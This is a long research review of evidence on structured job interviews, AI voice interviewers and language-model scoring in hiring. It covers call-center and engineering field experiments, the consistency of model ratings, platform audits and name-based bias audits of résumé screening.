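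The largest test of a fully structured interview is *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* (McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion, 2010), which examined whether interviewers favor applicants of their own race or gender. Of the eight earlier studies it lists on race, five found some favoritism, and the two largest effects came from samples of 153 and 160 people. Nine of ten earlier studies on gender found none.

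McCarthy and colleagues studied 19,931 applicants for professional jobs at a US government agency. The agency randomly assigned each applicant to a panel of two interviewers, drawn from a pool of 207, for three interviews of about 20 minutes each. The process had all 15 components of structure, including two days of training for the interviewers. Ratings were not associated with the applicant's race or gender, or with whether these matched the interviewer's.

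If interviewers had treated some groups coldly enough to hurt their answers, those groups should have received lower ratings, so the result is also mild evidence against a large effect of interviewer manner in a process this controlled. Some combinations of interviewer and applicant have less data than the total suggests, because only 700 applicants were Black, six interviewers were Hispanic and eight were Asian. Researchers also can't tell from this study which of the 15 components were responsible for the result, because every applicant got all of them.

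Few employers do this. Even in the research literature, Levashina and colleagues found that a typical structured interview used about six of the 15 components. Only 5% of the interviews they reviewed limited small talk, which is where shared hobbies come up and where interviewers form impressions before asking any job-related questions. In one study they cite, those first impressions were related to actual job offers.

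Structure reduces the influence of self-presentation but doesn't eliminate it. Smiling, eye contact and similar behavior correlated with ratings at 0.40 in loosely structured interviews and 0.30 in highly structured ones. For verbal tactics such as self-promotion and flattery, the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Applicants who learned different habits of eye contact, or who come from places where praising oneself is rude, are still at some disadvantage. Accent can also affect the score when interviewers rate oral communication, one of the eight qualities in the government agency's past-behavior interview, unless the scale's descriptions are about being understood.

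Structured interviews also can't help applicants who never get an interview. In the 12 experiments with actors, a perfectly fair interview would have cut the majority applicants' advantage in job offers only from 145% to 53%, because the rest came from the callback stage.

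## What happened when AI replaced human interviewers?

Most employers won't take as much trouble over interviews as the US government agency whose interviews showed no racial or gender gap. An AI interviewer is a cheaper way to get some of the same consistency, since one system interviews everyone. Researchers have tested AI interviewers on people applying for real jobs. In the largest experiment, human recruiters still made every hiring decision, so any change in who got hired came from the interview stage or from how recruiters reacted to interviews they hadn't conducted.

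### The call-center experiment

PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm in the Philippines, hires customer-service staff for large US and European companies at salaries of about $280 to $435 a month. It received 70,884 applications between March 7 and June 7, 2025. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the firm randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent (40,103), an interview with a human recruiter (13,557), or a choice between the two (13,396).

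Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted themselves. The firm's scheduling software assigned a recruiter to review each interview the AI conducted. Recruiters therefore always knew whether an AI had asked the questions.

Applicants assigned to the AI did better at every stage:

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
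| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Per 1,000 applicants, the AI led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work, and eight more still employed a month later.

The retention gain came entirely from more people starting work. In this industry, many people accept an offer and then skip the training or fail a background check. Among those who accepted, 73% of people interviewed by AI started work, compared with 69% of those interviewed by humans. In both groups, 82% of those who started lasted a month. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, reports that AI-interviewed hires who started the job were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

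The difference in starting rates among those who accepted is uncertain. A core team of 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications, so results from the same recruiter aren't independent. After adjustment for this, the difference is within the range that chance could produce, but the rise in offers is still larger than chance would be likely to produce.

One month is a short time to judge an employee. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel still report 12% more offers and add that the hired workers' productivity did not decline.

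PSG supplied the data but, according to the paper, had no role in the analysis. On August 1, 2025, after the study had ended, Jabarian became the firm's unpaid chief AI economist, and the two sides renewed a five-year research partnership. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes the experiment as the first of many in a research program he leads. A Google Cloud research program was among the funders.

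For *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) filed a plan dated March 7, the day the experiment began. The plan committed them to reporting offers, job starts and retention, which is the best protection against selective reporting. It did not cover the analyses that use applicants' test scores, so those deserve more caution.

### What the AI did differently

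Jabarian and Henkel used a Google language model to sort transcripts the firm shared for 34,109 applications. On average, AI interviews covered 6.8 of the guide's 14 topics and human interviews covered 5.5. Half of the AI interviews and a quarter of the human ones covered ten or more topics.

The AI's interviews are more structured and consistent than the recruiters', but they still respond to what each applicant says. Jabarian and Henkel call this "controlled variance" in the 2026 version. When many recruiters each interview a little differently, those differences add noise to what the firm learns, and the AI removes some of it. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the disagreement between separate interviewers comes from the conversation itself. However, Jabarian and Henkel did not interview the same applicant twice, so they have no direct measure of reliability.

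In the 2025 data, the AI's consistency was uneven. More than a third of its interviews covered three topics or fewer, about the same share as for human recruiters. But only about an eighth covered four to nine topics, compared with a third of the recruiters' interviews. Once an AI interview got past three topics, it usually went through most of the guide, while human recruiters often stopped partway.

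Recruiters often ended interviews early because they had found a reason to reject the applicant. They screened people out during 25% of their interviews, for reasons such as a long commute or a clash with school, compared with 7% for the AI. Many of these rejections were probably right, but a call that ends after three questions leaves too short a record for anyone else to check the decision. The recruiter's first impression may also have influenced how quickly the call ended. An AI that keeps going gives a borderline applicant more chances to say something useful. The paper doesn't report screen-outs by group, so it doesn't show which applicants benefited.

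Other AI interviews were lost because 5% of applicants refused to talk to the AI and it failed in 7% of calls. These failures came on top of ordinary phone trouble, which was about equally common with the AI (11%) and recruiters (10%). Applicants were also busy or disengaged more often when the AI called. None of these figures is broken down by age, gender or accent either.

Other employers might see more failures with an off-the-shelf system. This vendor's speech recognition handled Filipino-accented English, and its language model had been fine-tuned on thousands of proprietary interviews. If human recruiters conducted those interviews, the model could also have learned their habits, including any tendency to press some applicants harder than others.

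More comprehensive interviews explain only part of the rise in offers. Jabarian and Henkel call an interview comprehensive if it opens and closes naturally, covers at least eight topics and engages the applicant. With controls, the AI's interviews were about 5 percentage points more likely to be comprehensive, and a comprehensive interview raised the chance of an offer by about 10 points. Multiplying the two gives about half a point of the one-point rise in offers. The rest could come from better answers within each topic, since applicants also spoke differently to the AI, or from the recruiters.

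### Did recruiters go easier on the AI's interviews?

Recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores than their own. At the firm's walk-in sites, where recruiters had to log a score from 1 to 3, the average was 2.01 for AI interviews and 1.90 for their own. They rated 28% of their own interviews as poor but only 15% of the AI's. They rated nearly the same share as good (18% of their own and 17% of the AI's), so the AI's higher average came from fewer poor ratings. Their written comments were negative for 38% of their own interviews and 28% of the AI's.

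Stronger applicants in the AI group can't explain this, because assignment was random. The AI group also averaged slightly lower on the language test, at 3.15 out of 6 compared with 3.24, and the two groups' analytical scores were about the same.

The AI may have drawn better answers out of similar people, as Jabarian and Henkel believe, or recruiters may have been more lenient. The design can't fully separate these explanations, because using AI changed both who asked the questions and whether the recruiter judging the interview had taken part in it. To separate them, the firm would have needed a fourth group, in which one recruiter held the interview and another judged the recording.

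There are plausible reasons for leniency. In a survey after the experiment, 61% of the firm's recruiters expected AI-led interviews to be of lower quality than human ones, and a recruiter who thinks the interviewer did a poor job may forgive a thin answer. At the walk-in sites, recruiters also interviewed applicants face to face, while the AI interviewed them by phone. A recruiter judging from a recording has less chance to react to someone's clothes or appearance. That would reduce bias, but so could phone interviews by humans.

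Leniency by recruiters doesn't seem to explain the additional hires, because lowering their standards should have brought in weaker workers who left sooner or were less productive. In the AI group, 68% of offers led to a job start, compared with 65% in the human group. Retention after starting was the same, and the 2026 version reports no fall in productivity.

This evidence is strong but not conclusive. If recruiters are too strict when they judge their own interviews, and reject people who could do the job, then judging the AI's interviews more leniently would produce more hires of equal quality, which is what the firm saw. The longer wait for an offer may also have mattered. Among online applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. People who are still available after a week probably have fewer other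 options, so they may be more likely to turn up.

Among the 61 recruiters who judged at least 25 applicants from each type of interview, 69% made offers at a higher rate after AI interviews. Recruiters with lower offer rates after human interviews also tended to have lower rates after AI interviews (a correlation of 0.87), although some of this reflects differences between sites and jobs. If a recruiter was harder on one group of applicants, having an AI ask the questions did not prevent it.

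### How recruiters weighed the evidence

Recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores but relied on those scores less. In a regression with controls, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points when the recruiter had held the interview, and by 7.1 points when the AI had. The corresponding increase for the language test was 11.5 points with human interviews and 13.7 with AI interviews. This difference is only borderline significant, and it is smaller and no longer significant when the analysis includes online applicants.

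The interview's influence dropped most among recruiters who said they cared more about interviews than tests. These recruiters seem to trust a conversation more when they take part in it. Relying less on the interview could improve their decisions, because interviewers easily build a story out of uninformative answers.

Giving the language test more weight could also change who gets hired. Recruiters have a lot of discretion in scoring an interview and none in scoring the test. If discrimination grows with discretion, as Nunley and colleagues argue, this shift leaves less room for discrimination. Because the test covers reading and writing, it would help applicants with a strong accent and good written English, and hurt those who speak English well but had less schooling in it. The net effect on any group could be positive or negative.

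### Who chose the AI

When applicants could choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI, including 82% of online applicants and 69% of those at the walk-in sites. The way the firm offered the choice favored the AI, which may help explain why so many picked a technology that most of them had never tried. The firm's scheduling page told applicants that the AI could call at their convenience, while a human interview depended on the recruiter's availability. If they didn't respond in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose.

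Most survey respondents chose the AI interviewer even if they thought AI would hurt them at work. The share was 65% in that group, compared with 77% among those who thought AI would help them.

Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.5 out of 100 in the analytical test, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. One possible reason is that people who are unsure of their English find a machine less intimidating, though Jabarian and Henkel didn't test this.

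This sorting makes ordinary company data misleading. If an employer lets applicants choose their interviewer and then compares results, the AI's interviewees will look worse even if the AI is the better interviewer. Recruiters could also start to treat the choice as a sign of weakness. At the walk-in sites, they knew what each applicant had chosen because they had asked. An applicant with good reasons to prefer the AI, such as a job with awkward hours, would then be judged by the lower test scores of others who chose it. Jabarian has since written a paper with Pëllumb Reshidi, *Choice as Signal*, on how to design AI adoption in screening.

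### Did the AI discriminate less?

The only direct evidence on bias comes from a survey that asked applicants whether they had felt discriminated against by the recruiter because of their gender identity. In the AI group, 3.30% said yes, compared with 5.98% in the human group (p = 0.02). Jabarian cites this result in the Chicago Booth article, which says the AI interviewers appear to have avoided some biases.

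That reading goes further than the data allow. In the AI group, 62 of 1,880 people said yes, as did 22 of 368 in the human group. (The paper prints totals of 1,818 and 346, which seem to leave out those who said yes.) If ten fewer people in the human group had said yes, the two percentages would have been about equal. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. The survey had about a dozen questions on the interview. If the answers were unrelated, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one question showed a gap this significant by luck. The two groups gave similar answers when asked how fair the interview was in general (p = 0.68).

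Applicants can also misjudge whether they faced discrimination. They see only their own interviews, so they can't tell whether the interviewer asked someone else better questions. They may also be slower to suspect a machine of sexism than a person. And since human recruiters still made the decisions, a biased recruiter could have rejected an applicant whom the AI treated politely, without the applicant knowing about the bias.

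The better test would compare offer rates for men and women under each kind of interviewer. The August 2025 version of the paper doesn't report offer rates by gender or any other characteristic. Jabarian and Henkel had each applicant's gender but used it only as a control variable. The abstract of the 2026 version mentions no results by group either.

Even with more than 50,000 applications, this experiment could have missed a modest change in the gap between men's and women's offer rates. About 60% of the applicants were women, and with these group sizes and offer rates, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 1.6 percentage points. For example, if men and women received offers at equal rates after human interviews, but 9.7% of men and 8.1% of women received them after AI interviews, the adverse impact ratio with AI would be 0.84. The experiment would miss that difference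 one time in five. Smaller employers have almost no chance of finding such a difference in their own data.

In the call centers, the AI covered more topics than human interviewers, rejected fewer people mid-call and led to more hires who did at least as well. These results support only a limited claim about bias, because it is unknown whether the additional hires came evenly from every group.

### An AI interview for engineers

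Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested an AI interviewer that questioned and scored applicants before a human interview. Their paper, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, is an updated version of *Better Together*.

Aka and colleagues worked with micro1, a recruitment platform, and two of the four authors are affiliated with it. The platform's AI holds a 30- to 40-minute conversation with follow-up questions and, for technical jobs, a short coding task. It then writes a report that rates each skill on a four-level scale, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior," and gives an overall score. The prompts behind the ratings are proprietary, so the researchers could describe the system's inputs and outputs but not how it arrived at its scores.

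In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four engineering jobs. The platform invited all of them to the AI interview, and 1,108 finished it. Aka and colleagues randomly divided those 1,108 between two sets of recruiters. Both sets saw the résumé and an automated résumé score, but only one saw the AI's report. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had picked whom.

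Among finalists chosen with the AI's report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The estimated difference is 17.5 points if no-shows count as failures and 20.4 points if they are excluded. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 140 finalists. The 17.5-point difference has a standard error of 8.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points.

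The recruiters who saw the report chose people who had slightly weaker résumés but demonstrated better skills. This makes sense because the résumé scores bunched near a ceiling of 96.5 and couldn't distinguish among the strongest applicants. In a larger historical dataset, the AI's ratings also improved predictions of who would pass a final interview. They helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information.

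The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job. Aka and colleagues randomly sent 25,536 of them to an AI interview, which about a quarter finished. The other applicants went straight to recruiters. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the final interview, 19 from the AI group passed and 12 from the other group did, a gap of 20 percentage points. When Aka and colleagues randomly reshuffled the group labels, they got a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

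Some of the difference may also reflect motivation. Five months later, 21% of the people who finished the AI interview but failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never finished it. People who finish a long interview seem to be looking harder for work, and they may also prepare better for the final interview.

### What the engineering experiments say about bias

These results provide little evidence on whether an AI interviewer is fairer than a human one, because the study compared the AI interview with résumé screening, not with a human interview at the same stage. The measure of success was also a human hiring manager's verdict. If the managers favored certain accents or mannerisms, an AI that favored the same ones would look more accurate. Keeping managers blind to the experiment prevents them from favoring the AI's picks on purpose, but it doesn't remove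 their own preferences. Aka and colleagues had no data on how the hires performed at work.

An outside expert, a senior developer, read 60 of the transcripts to check the AI's ratings. In 96.1% of 180 judgments, the expert and the AI agreed on whether the candidate had shown any proficiency. In all seven disagreements, the expert was harsher. This is good evidence that the AI can assess a transcript, but it can't show whether the AI misheard a candidate or skipped a useful follow-up question.

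The same problem affects a finding about dishonest résumés. About 21% of those who finished the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar." Aka and colleagues treat these candidates as having misreported their skills. Many probably had, but some may have understood the technology and struggled to explain it aloud in a second language. The rate hardly differed between men and women, which is mildly reassuring. The paper also compares candidates by age, experience and résumé score, but not by accent or native language.

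Aka and colleagues ranked candidates by résumé score and by AI score, and found that the AI ranking tended to move younger, less experienced candidates up. The third of candidates who gained the most from the AI ranking had 2.7 years of experience on average, and the third who lost the most had 5.6. An employer may want this for a junior job, but one that adopts such a system for other jobs should check whether it is marking older applicants down.

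The clearest group difference arose before the AI scored anyone. After adjustment for education, experience and age, women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out before finishing the interview. About a quarter of applicants finished, so the adverse impact ratio was roughly 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. The loss may be larger in other formats. Aka and colleagues report that when Avery and colleagues required about 3,000 applicants for US tech jobs to record answers for an AI to assess, the share who continued fell by about 53%, and the requirement deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most.

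## Does an AI score the same candidate consistently?

Recruiters did all the judging in the call-center experiment, but many products use a model to score candidates. About a quarter of the variation in human ratings comes from differences in judgment, which a perfectly consistent scorer would eliminate. Language models are not perfectly consistent, and how far they fall short varies widely.

### Fifty ratings of one answer

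Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate answers to ten behavioral questions, such as how the candidate had handled a conflict or a failure. They prompted each model to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and give one of five ratings, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire." They repeated each request 10 to 50 times, for a total of 4,600 ratings. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero or the lowest available setting.

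In 62% of the combinations of answer, company, seniority and model, the rating never changed. The table gives two measures of repeatability for five of the models. The intraclass correlation compares the differences between answers with the variation in repeated ratings of the same answer, and a value of 1 means the repeated ratings did not vary. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of answers in any test run that got the same rating in every repeat.

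| Model | Intraclass correlation | Same rating every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.85 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 80–100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.34 | 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.16 | 10–50% |

The two measures differ on whether GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3 Flash is more consistent, so a vendor could quote whichever favors its product. GPT-5.4 mini rated nearly every answer "Leaning Hire," so it often repeated its ratings, but the few changes were large compared with the small differences between its ratings of different answers. Gemini 3 Flash changed its ratings more, but it also spread them more widely across answers, so the changes had less effect on how the answers ranked.

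Seven of the nine models had an intraclass correlation between 0.65 and 0.85 across repeated scorings of the same answers. The closest human comparison is the 0.74 between members of the same panel, who also hear identical answers. Matching that figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a model should agree with its own earlier scores more easily than two interviewers agree with each other.

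A second run costs almost nothing, though, unlike a second interviewer. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five runs of a model with a reliability of 0.73 raises the reliability to 0.93. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 would reach about 0.66 with ten runs.

### Ratings that bunch together

About 77% of ratings were "Leaning Hire," 0.4% were "Strong Hire," and none were "No Hire." Zhu and colleagues calculate that the five-point scale carried about as much information as a two-point one.

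The test answers explain some of this. There was only one per question, and all ten came from a popular online collection of model answers for interview preparation. Ten decent answers should get similar ratings. Without very bad and very good answers, the benchmark can't show whether the models would have used the rest of the scale. The lack of variety also lowers the intraclass correlations, because the answers differed so little in quality.

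Results from scoring short answers, rather than interviews, suggest that small differences between runs matter little when the answers themselves differ widely. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each scored 996 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. The reliability of a single run was between 0.94 and 0.98, even though the GPT model gave exactly the same score in only 36% of comparisons and its scores differed by 0.24 points on average.

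Real applicants for the same job may resemble the first case more than the second. Many prepare with the same websites or chatbots. An employer that gets 500 candidates rated "Leaning Hire" still has to choose among them.

### A new model is a new interviewer

The nine models agreed with each other less than most of them agreed with themselves. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.52, and researchers who code texts usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. On the questions about tough feedback and conflict, GPT-5.4 Pro always chose "Leaning No Hire" and GPT-5.4 mini always chose "Leaning Hire." The three flagship models graded more harshly than the lightweight ones on all ten questions, by 0.31 points on average. An employer that switched from a lightweight model to a flagship one mid-campaign without changing its cutoff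 would start rejecting candidates it would have advanced before.

Zhu and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro ranked the answers very differently (a correlation of 0.31), while some models from rival companies agreed closely. I wouldn't read much into that, because with ten answers the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Also, in the same comparison, the two Gemini models correlated with each other at about 0.9, as did the two Claude models.

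In its reply to Privacy International's investigation of its hiring platform, Talenteria (2026) wrote that it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family since the tests and that it releases a new version about once a month. Privacy International objects that candidates who apply before an update are assessed differently from those who apply after it. The benchmark suggests the difference could be as large as a full grade.

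### Identical applications to real products

The investigation took place in January and February 2026. On Talenteria, the same human-written CV for a legal job scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 across identical listings. The investigators had set the platform to reject anyone below 6, and two of the ten identical candidates scored below that. On Manatal, the other platform, one CV for a technologist job received match scores of 55% and 78%.

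Talenteria also applied its rejection cutoff inconsistently, which limits how much consistent scoring can help. Several copies of the technologist's CV scored 2.83, but the software rejected only two of them.

Talenteria also sells AI video interviews, and the test of these comes closest to testing an AI interviewer. Two staff members did 16 sessions between them, repeating a scripted answer to each main question. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), they answered every improvised follow-up with the same promise to get back to the interviewer. In the legal interview, the scores ran from 4.9 to 6.0. The interviewing software sometimes asked a question twice or went silent until the candidate prompted it, so part of that range may come from the conversation rather than the scoring, though either would hurt an applicant in the same way.

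Talenteria accepts that AI evaluation varies somewhat and rightly points out that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. Privacy International's test can't show whether AI or human reviewers vary more, because it used only two people's CVs and no human raters.

### Asking for a score, a yes or a winner

The form of judgment an employer asks for also changes the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested this on résumés, where they could control which candidate was better. For each of 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to medicine, they used a language model to write a baseline résumé with only the required qualifications. They made 14 variants of each by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Fifteen experts from these fields checked the résumés and agreed with the intended order 81% of the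 time on average.

Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the 210 résumés in six formats:

- shortlist or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés
- a ranking of four résumés

Scores from 0 to 100 responded most reliably to changes in qualifications, followed by five-point ratings and then shortlist-or-reject decisions. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3, one of the four models, gave the baseline résumé an average score of 72.0 over 20 runs. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. When Roy and colleagues asked the model for a shortlist-or-reject decision instead, it shortlisted all three versions in all 20 runs, so its decisions were perfectly consistent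 but did not reflect the differences in qualifications.

The checklist gives a recruiter more to verify. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications but were worse at noticing removed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

The same score means different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A résumé that every model scored at 60 would pass the cutoff for the first two and fail it for the others. Even at the best cutoff, DeepSeek's scores matched its decisions only 78% of the time, with shortlisted and rejected candidates weighted equally.

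Side-by-side comparison was the least trustworthy format. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With those two models, the weaker résumé was more likely than not to win if it came second. When the models ranked four résumés, the best one also did best when it came last. An employer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie, which is easy for two finalists but impractical for 500 applicants.

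These résumés were short and tidy, while interview transcripts are longer and messier. The differences between formats may not carry over exactly, but order would probably still matter.

A format can also let the model decline to judge. A low score doesn't distinguish an answer that describes bad practice from one that leaves the matter open, perhaps because nobody asked a follow-up question. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) separated the two in 540 computer-written interview answers, with each answer in three wordings meant to have the same content. In the final test of 216 answers, one safeguard withheld a recommendation whenever equivalent wordings led to different results. It blocked 11 recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgments. Wording did change some outcomes, but checking for consistency was a poor way to find mistakes. The reference judgments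 are also a weak standard, since most came from the same family of models that wrote the answers.

### Do the scores predict job performance?

The best evidence on validity comes from a vendor and concerns an older technology. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, studied the scoring of asynchronous interviews at HireVue, where four of the five authors work. Thirty trained raters scored recorded answers from real applicants for qualities such as adaptability and problem solving. The researchers then fitted statistical models to predict those ratings from transcripts alone.

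The AI's scores correlated at 0.66 with the human ratings. When applicants were interviewed twice on the same quality, their two scores correlated at 0.72 on average, well above the 0.44 for human interviewers who meet the same applicant separately. The comparison is fair in one respect, because it includes applicants' good and bad days. Some of the consistency may come from applicants reusing a prepared answer.

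In five organizations, the scores correlated with job performance at 0.24, before any statistical correction. The comparable averages for human interviews are 0.28 when structured and 0.21 when unstructured. So the system predicted performance about as well as human interviewers do, despite its higher reliability. A model trained to imitate human ratings learns whatever influenced the raters, including things unrelated to the job.

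*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* reports that a computer's scores for spoken answers to a work simulation correlated at 0.66 to 0.74 with human scores, but only at 0.08 to 0.21 with supervisors' ratings of the same employees.

There is much less evidence on language models that both conduct and score the interview. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a chatbot asked questions meant to bring out personality, and language models scored the replies. The scores had some ability to predict work-related outcomes beyond what a personality questionnaire could predict. They were less accurate when replies were short or lacked context, so poor questioning limits how well the models can judge candidates. The engineering experiments described earlier measured whether candidates passed a later human interview, not their job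 performance.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation, plus a conflict of interest. It compares nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. All four authors work for Eightfold, the hiring-software company that makes Match Score. Across roughly 10,000 real applications, a successful candidate outscored an unsuccessful one 85% of the time with Match Score and 77% of the time with the best language model.

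"Successful" meant that the candidate got an on-site interview, an offer or the job, which measures agreement with recruiters, not validity. The employers were presumably Eightfold's customers, so their recruiters may have seen the Match Score before deciding. If so, the score partly influenced the outcomes it was tested against. The language models had no special training for the task and are now well out of date.

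Match Score also produced more equal selection rates. Its lowest adverse impact ratio for any racial group was 0.96, while the language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, even though the software had removed names from the résumés. Without data on job performance, it is impossible to tell how much of the language models' gap in selection rates was due to bias.

### Why averaging doesn't remove bias

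Averaging repeated ratings shrinks random error but not systematic error, which is the same in every rating. Suppose two applicants give equally good answers, worth 3.5 on a five-point scale. The model's ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it also takes 0.3 points off everyone in the second applicant's group. Averaging many ratings would bring the first applicant's score close to 3.5 and the second's close to 3.2.

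| Ratings averaged | Random error left (standard deviation) | Penalty left | Chance the first applicant ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 80% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 98% |

With a single rating, the second applicant still comes out ahead a third of the time by chance. After 25 ratings, the penalty puts that applicant behind almost every time.

The effect is smaller across a whole pool because applicants differ in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the employer advances 30% of the first group, the adverse impact ratio is 0.71 with one rating per person and 0.68 with no random error. Making the scorer more consistent therefore barely changes the disparity.

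Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, as a study outside hiring shows. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read what fans had written about an experience and predicted the ratings they gave it. Repeated predictions correlated at 0.992, but they differed systematically from the fans' own ratings, so more runs would not have closed the gap.

Privacy International's tests of two hiring platforms probably found a bias that averaging repeated scores would not remove. Both platforms scored CVs written by ChatGPT above the candidates' own, even though one of the ChatGPT versions had an unfilled placeholder where the degree should have been. Privacy International suspects the platforms were matching keywords, since ChatGPT had worked from the job description.

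Human biases partly cancel out across interviewers when they point in different directions, as they did for gender among the large US employers. When one model scores every applicant, its biases aren't offset in this way. Averaging the scores of different models should help more than rerunning one, but only with biases the models don't share. Developers can also correct for a known bias directly. Liff and colleagues added a penalty for differences between demographic groups to their training procedure, and accepted slightly lower agreement with the human raters.

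A model's bias is at least easier to measure than a person's. An auditor can change one detail in a transcript and have the model score both versions as often as necessary, whereas a recruiter would notice the repetition. With the numbers in the table, about 44 ratings of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3-point penalty on that transcript.

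## Do language models favour some names over others?

Auditors usually test a model for bias with a correspondence experiment, in which the model takes the recruiter's place and only the applicant's name changes. Early audits found that models preferred white names or marked down Black men. Most models released since 2024 either slightly favour Black and female names or show no detectable gap. The results also depend on how auditors ask the question.

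Almost all of this work uses résumés, and none of it uses a live interview. The name swaps therefore test how a model evaluates applicants, not how it questions them.

### The first audits

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. An employer can use one to find the résumés closest to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 publicly available résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, put a distinctively white or Black first name at the top of each résumé, and checked whose résumés were among the closest 10%. White names had a significant advantage in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. When the tests compared men's names, white names had the advantage every time.

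Part of this was a reaction to rare names. In the main test, the white names were about five and a half times as common as the Black ones in a large text collection, to match the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan reran the test with white names as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 52% of the tests and white names in 22%. Whether a model reacts to race or to rarity makes little difference to a Black applicant with an unusual name, but it matters when comparing audits, because two teams can get opposite results from the same model by choosing different names.

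In the next large audit, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model that writes answers, score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for entry-level jobs. They randomised each résumé's work history, education, skills and name. Compared with white men who had similar résumés, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. An audit of race alone would have missed most of these differences, because the average gap between Black and white applicants was only 0.07 points.

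GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a small average gap can reflect larger changes to a few résumés. If every change was five points, a gap of 0.30 points means that about six more résumés in a hundred dropped five points than rose five points. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The published version of the study covered five models. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the team's summary for VoxDev, reports that all five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower.

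### Eight versions of each teacher

The audit closest to a real interview is *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024). Gaebler and his coauthors used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and a video interview. In the videos, applicants answered set questions about their teaching style, their experience and hypothetical classroom situations, and nobody asked follow-up questions. Speech-recognition software transcribed the answers. Two-thirds of the applicants were women, 45% were Black and 39% were white.

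The models received the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript. They wrote a short summary of each candidate and then gave several ratings from 1 to 5, including an overall recommendation that ran from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire."

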